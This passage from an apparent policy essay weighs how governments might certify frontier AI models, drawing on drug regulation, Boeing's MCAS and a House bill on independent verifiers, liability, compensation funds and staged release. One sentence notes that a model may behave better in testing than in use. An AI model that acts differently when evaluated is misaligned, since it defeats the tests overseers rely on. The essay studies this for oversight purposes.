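A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer or customer can alter a model by training it further or connecting it to other software, so the regulator must decide which changes create a new product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differed only in their safeguards. The FAA faced a similar problem when Boeing changed MCAS during certification.

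Regulators also know a good deal about how drugs fail. They can estimate how often a drug damages the liver by measuring the damage in thousands of similar patients. Nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe, and the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to break a model's safeguards with the stress tests of American mortgage institutions before 2008, which did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

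Enforcement is also harder for AI models than for drugs. An unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it. Developers might train models secretly or move abroad. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing after approval. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies five years later.

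Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval regime for AI. Training the largest models uses so much computing power that data centres could help regulators detect it. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a general power to block new drugs, and developed alongside better trials and statistics. Their argument supports building up testing and incident reports before relying on a broad veto. They acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen while regulators are still learning.

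### The case for and against mandatory vetting

Supporters of mandatory vetting can argue that lawsuits cannot deter a developer from risking more harm than it could pay for. If a company worth $200 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $20 billion. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $2 billion. Compensation also comes too late to prevent a disaster, as Khan notes. A certifier can require tests beforehand that the company would not choose to run.

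Critics reply that the tests are not good enough to justify blocking a product. By the threshold calculation used for drugs, if the possible harm is 1,000 times the benefit, approval is right only when the chance of harm is below about 0.1 per cent. Even if releases were independent and equally risky, a regulator would need about 3,000 releases without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below that limit. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same results, and fear of blame might determine the decision.

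Vetting could also protect large companies from competition. A new company would face the full cost of audits and evaluations just as it began to catch up. The House of Representatives bill reduces this problem by limiting IVOs to very large developers, but a smaller company could still train a dangerous model. The department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

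Mandatory testing is easier to defend than a broad power to refuse approval. It gives officials information whether or not they can stop a release, and it applies equally to models that turn out to be harmless. Refusing approval is easiest to defend when a developer has skipped a required test or failed one that had a clear standard set in advance.

### What differs for AI

Khan counts about five frontier developers. With so few applicants, the government could test every major model itself and would not need a large market of private testers. But each developer would be an important client for an IVO and a powerful opponent for an agency. If the government blocked a model, the company and its customers would know exactly what they had lost. Wrongly refusing a model may therefore attract more blame than wrongly refusing a drug usually does.

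Delays hurt developers more when new models come out often. If a new model stays competitive for six months, a 45-day suspension takes up about a quarter of that time. Frequent releases also put pressure on examiners, who may still be studying one version when the next arrives. A certifier could save time by testing only what had changed, but it would need its own evidence that the rest behaved as before. Boeing's description of MCAS shows the danger of relying on the applicant for that evidence.

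Officials could be too strict or too lenient in approving AI models because the potential harms vary so much. Officials who fear a single disaster with thousands of deaths may refuse models that are probably safe. They may also pay too little attention to many small harms that nobody can trace to a model. If criminals used a model in 1,000 unrelated attacks that each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the bill's $1 billion threshold.

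Competition between countries also limits what refusing approval can achieve. If a foreign developer is about to release an equally dangerous model, blocking the American one may only delay the danger. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. But officials should have to show that a foreign equivalent exists, because otherwise any developer could cite foreign competition to escape scrutiny. Competition does not always lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe's drug rules, once weaker than America's, became stricter over time.

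### Remedies for both kinds of error

Taking the choice of assessor away from developers would reduce false approvals without raising the standard a model has to meet. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. The Gujarat experiment supports this, though it also changed how auditors were paid and added checks on their readings. Khan proposes instead that the government do the assessments. That would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but officials who answer to the White House may face political pressure.

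An independent accident investigator could examine both mistaken approvals and mistaken suspensions. Under the House bill, developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours to the Commerce official who licenses the IVOs, and who might therefore be reluctant to find that one had done poor work. The National Transportation Safety Board does not certify aircraft, so it was free to criticise both Boeing and the FAA after the door-plug accident. A similar body for AI should also investigate long suspensions, so that officials face the same scrutiny for wrongly blocking a model as for wrongly approving one.

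Liability could be limited to breaches of mandatory duties, such as running a listed test or passing on a warning. An assessor could then avoid liability by performing these duties rather than by opposing the release. This would expose IVOs to more lawsuits than the bill does, but to fewer than a general duty to prevent harm would. Congress could cap damages and, as the EU does with notified bodies, require assessors to carry insurance. The Commerce Department would have to write the list of duties and update it often, because assessors would have reason to keep their own list short.

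A compensation fund, like the vaccine programme, would pay victims without making them prove that an assessor was careless. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, the fund would raise $1 billion annually, which a single incident at the bottom of the bill's catastrophic range could use up. The fund would need government backing for larger incidents, and it could not help people who did not know that AI had harmed them. Because it would not determine whether the certifier had made a mistake, it would work best alongside an independent investigator.

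Publishing reasons would make weak decisions easier to challenge. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones, which may do most of the damage in a fast-moving market. The Secretary could publish a short explanation of each provisional order within a few days, leaving out details that would help attackers. Certifiers should publicly explain approvals as well as refusals, including any warnings they rejected, because approvals are the decisions most likely to cause a disaster.

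Court review protects developers against unjustified refusals, but on its own it could make officials too lenient, because a developer can sue when the government blocks its model, while people at risk from a released model usually cannot challenge the approval. Courts could let public-interest groups argue that a certifier skipped a mandatory step, much as Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged the approval of Volkswagen's software update. Judges are better placed to decide whether officials ran a required test than whether a model is safe. Letting a court review an emergency suspension after two weeks would give the Secretary time to act without making the developer wait for a final order.

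Staged release can reduce both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals because the certifier does not have to choose between full release and refusal. A developer could first give a model to a few hundred security teams, then to business customers, and finally to the public. Early problems would affect fewer people, and useful work could begin before testing ended. Staged release suits closed models but not open-weight ones, because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Each stage should end on a fixed date unless the certifier publishes a reason to extend it, so that officials cannot hold a model back indefinitely by doing nothing.
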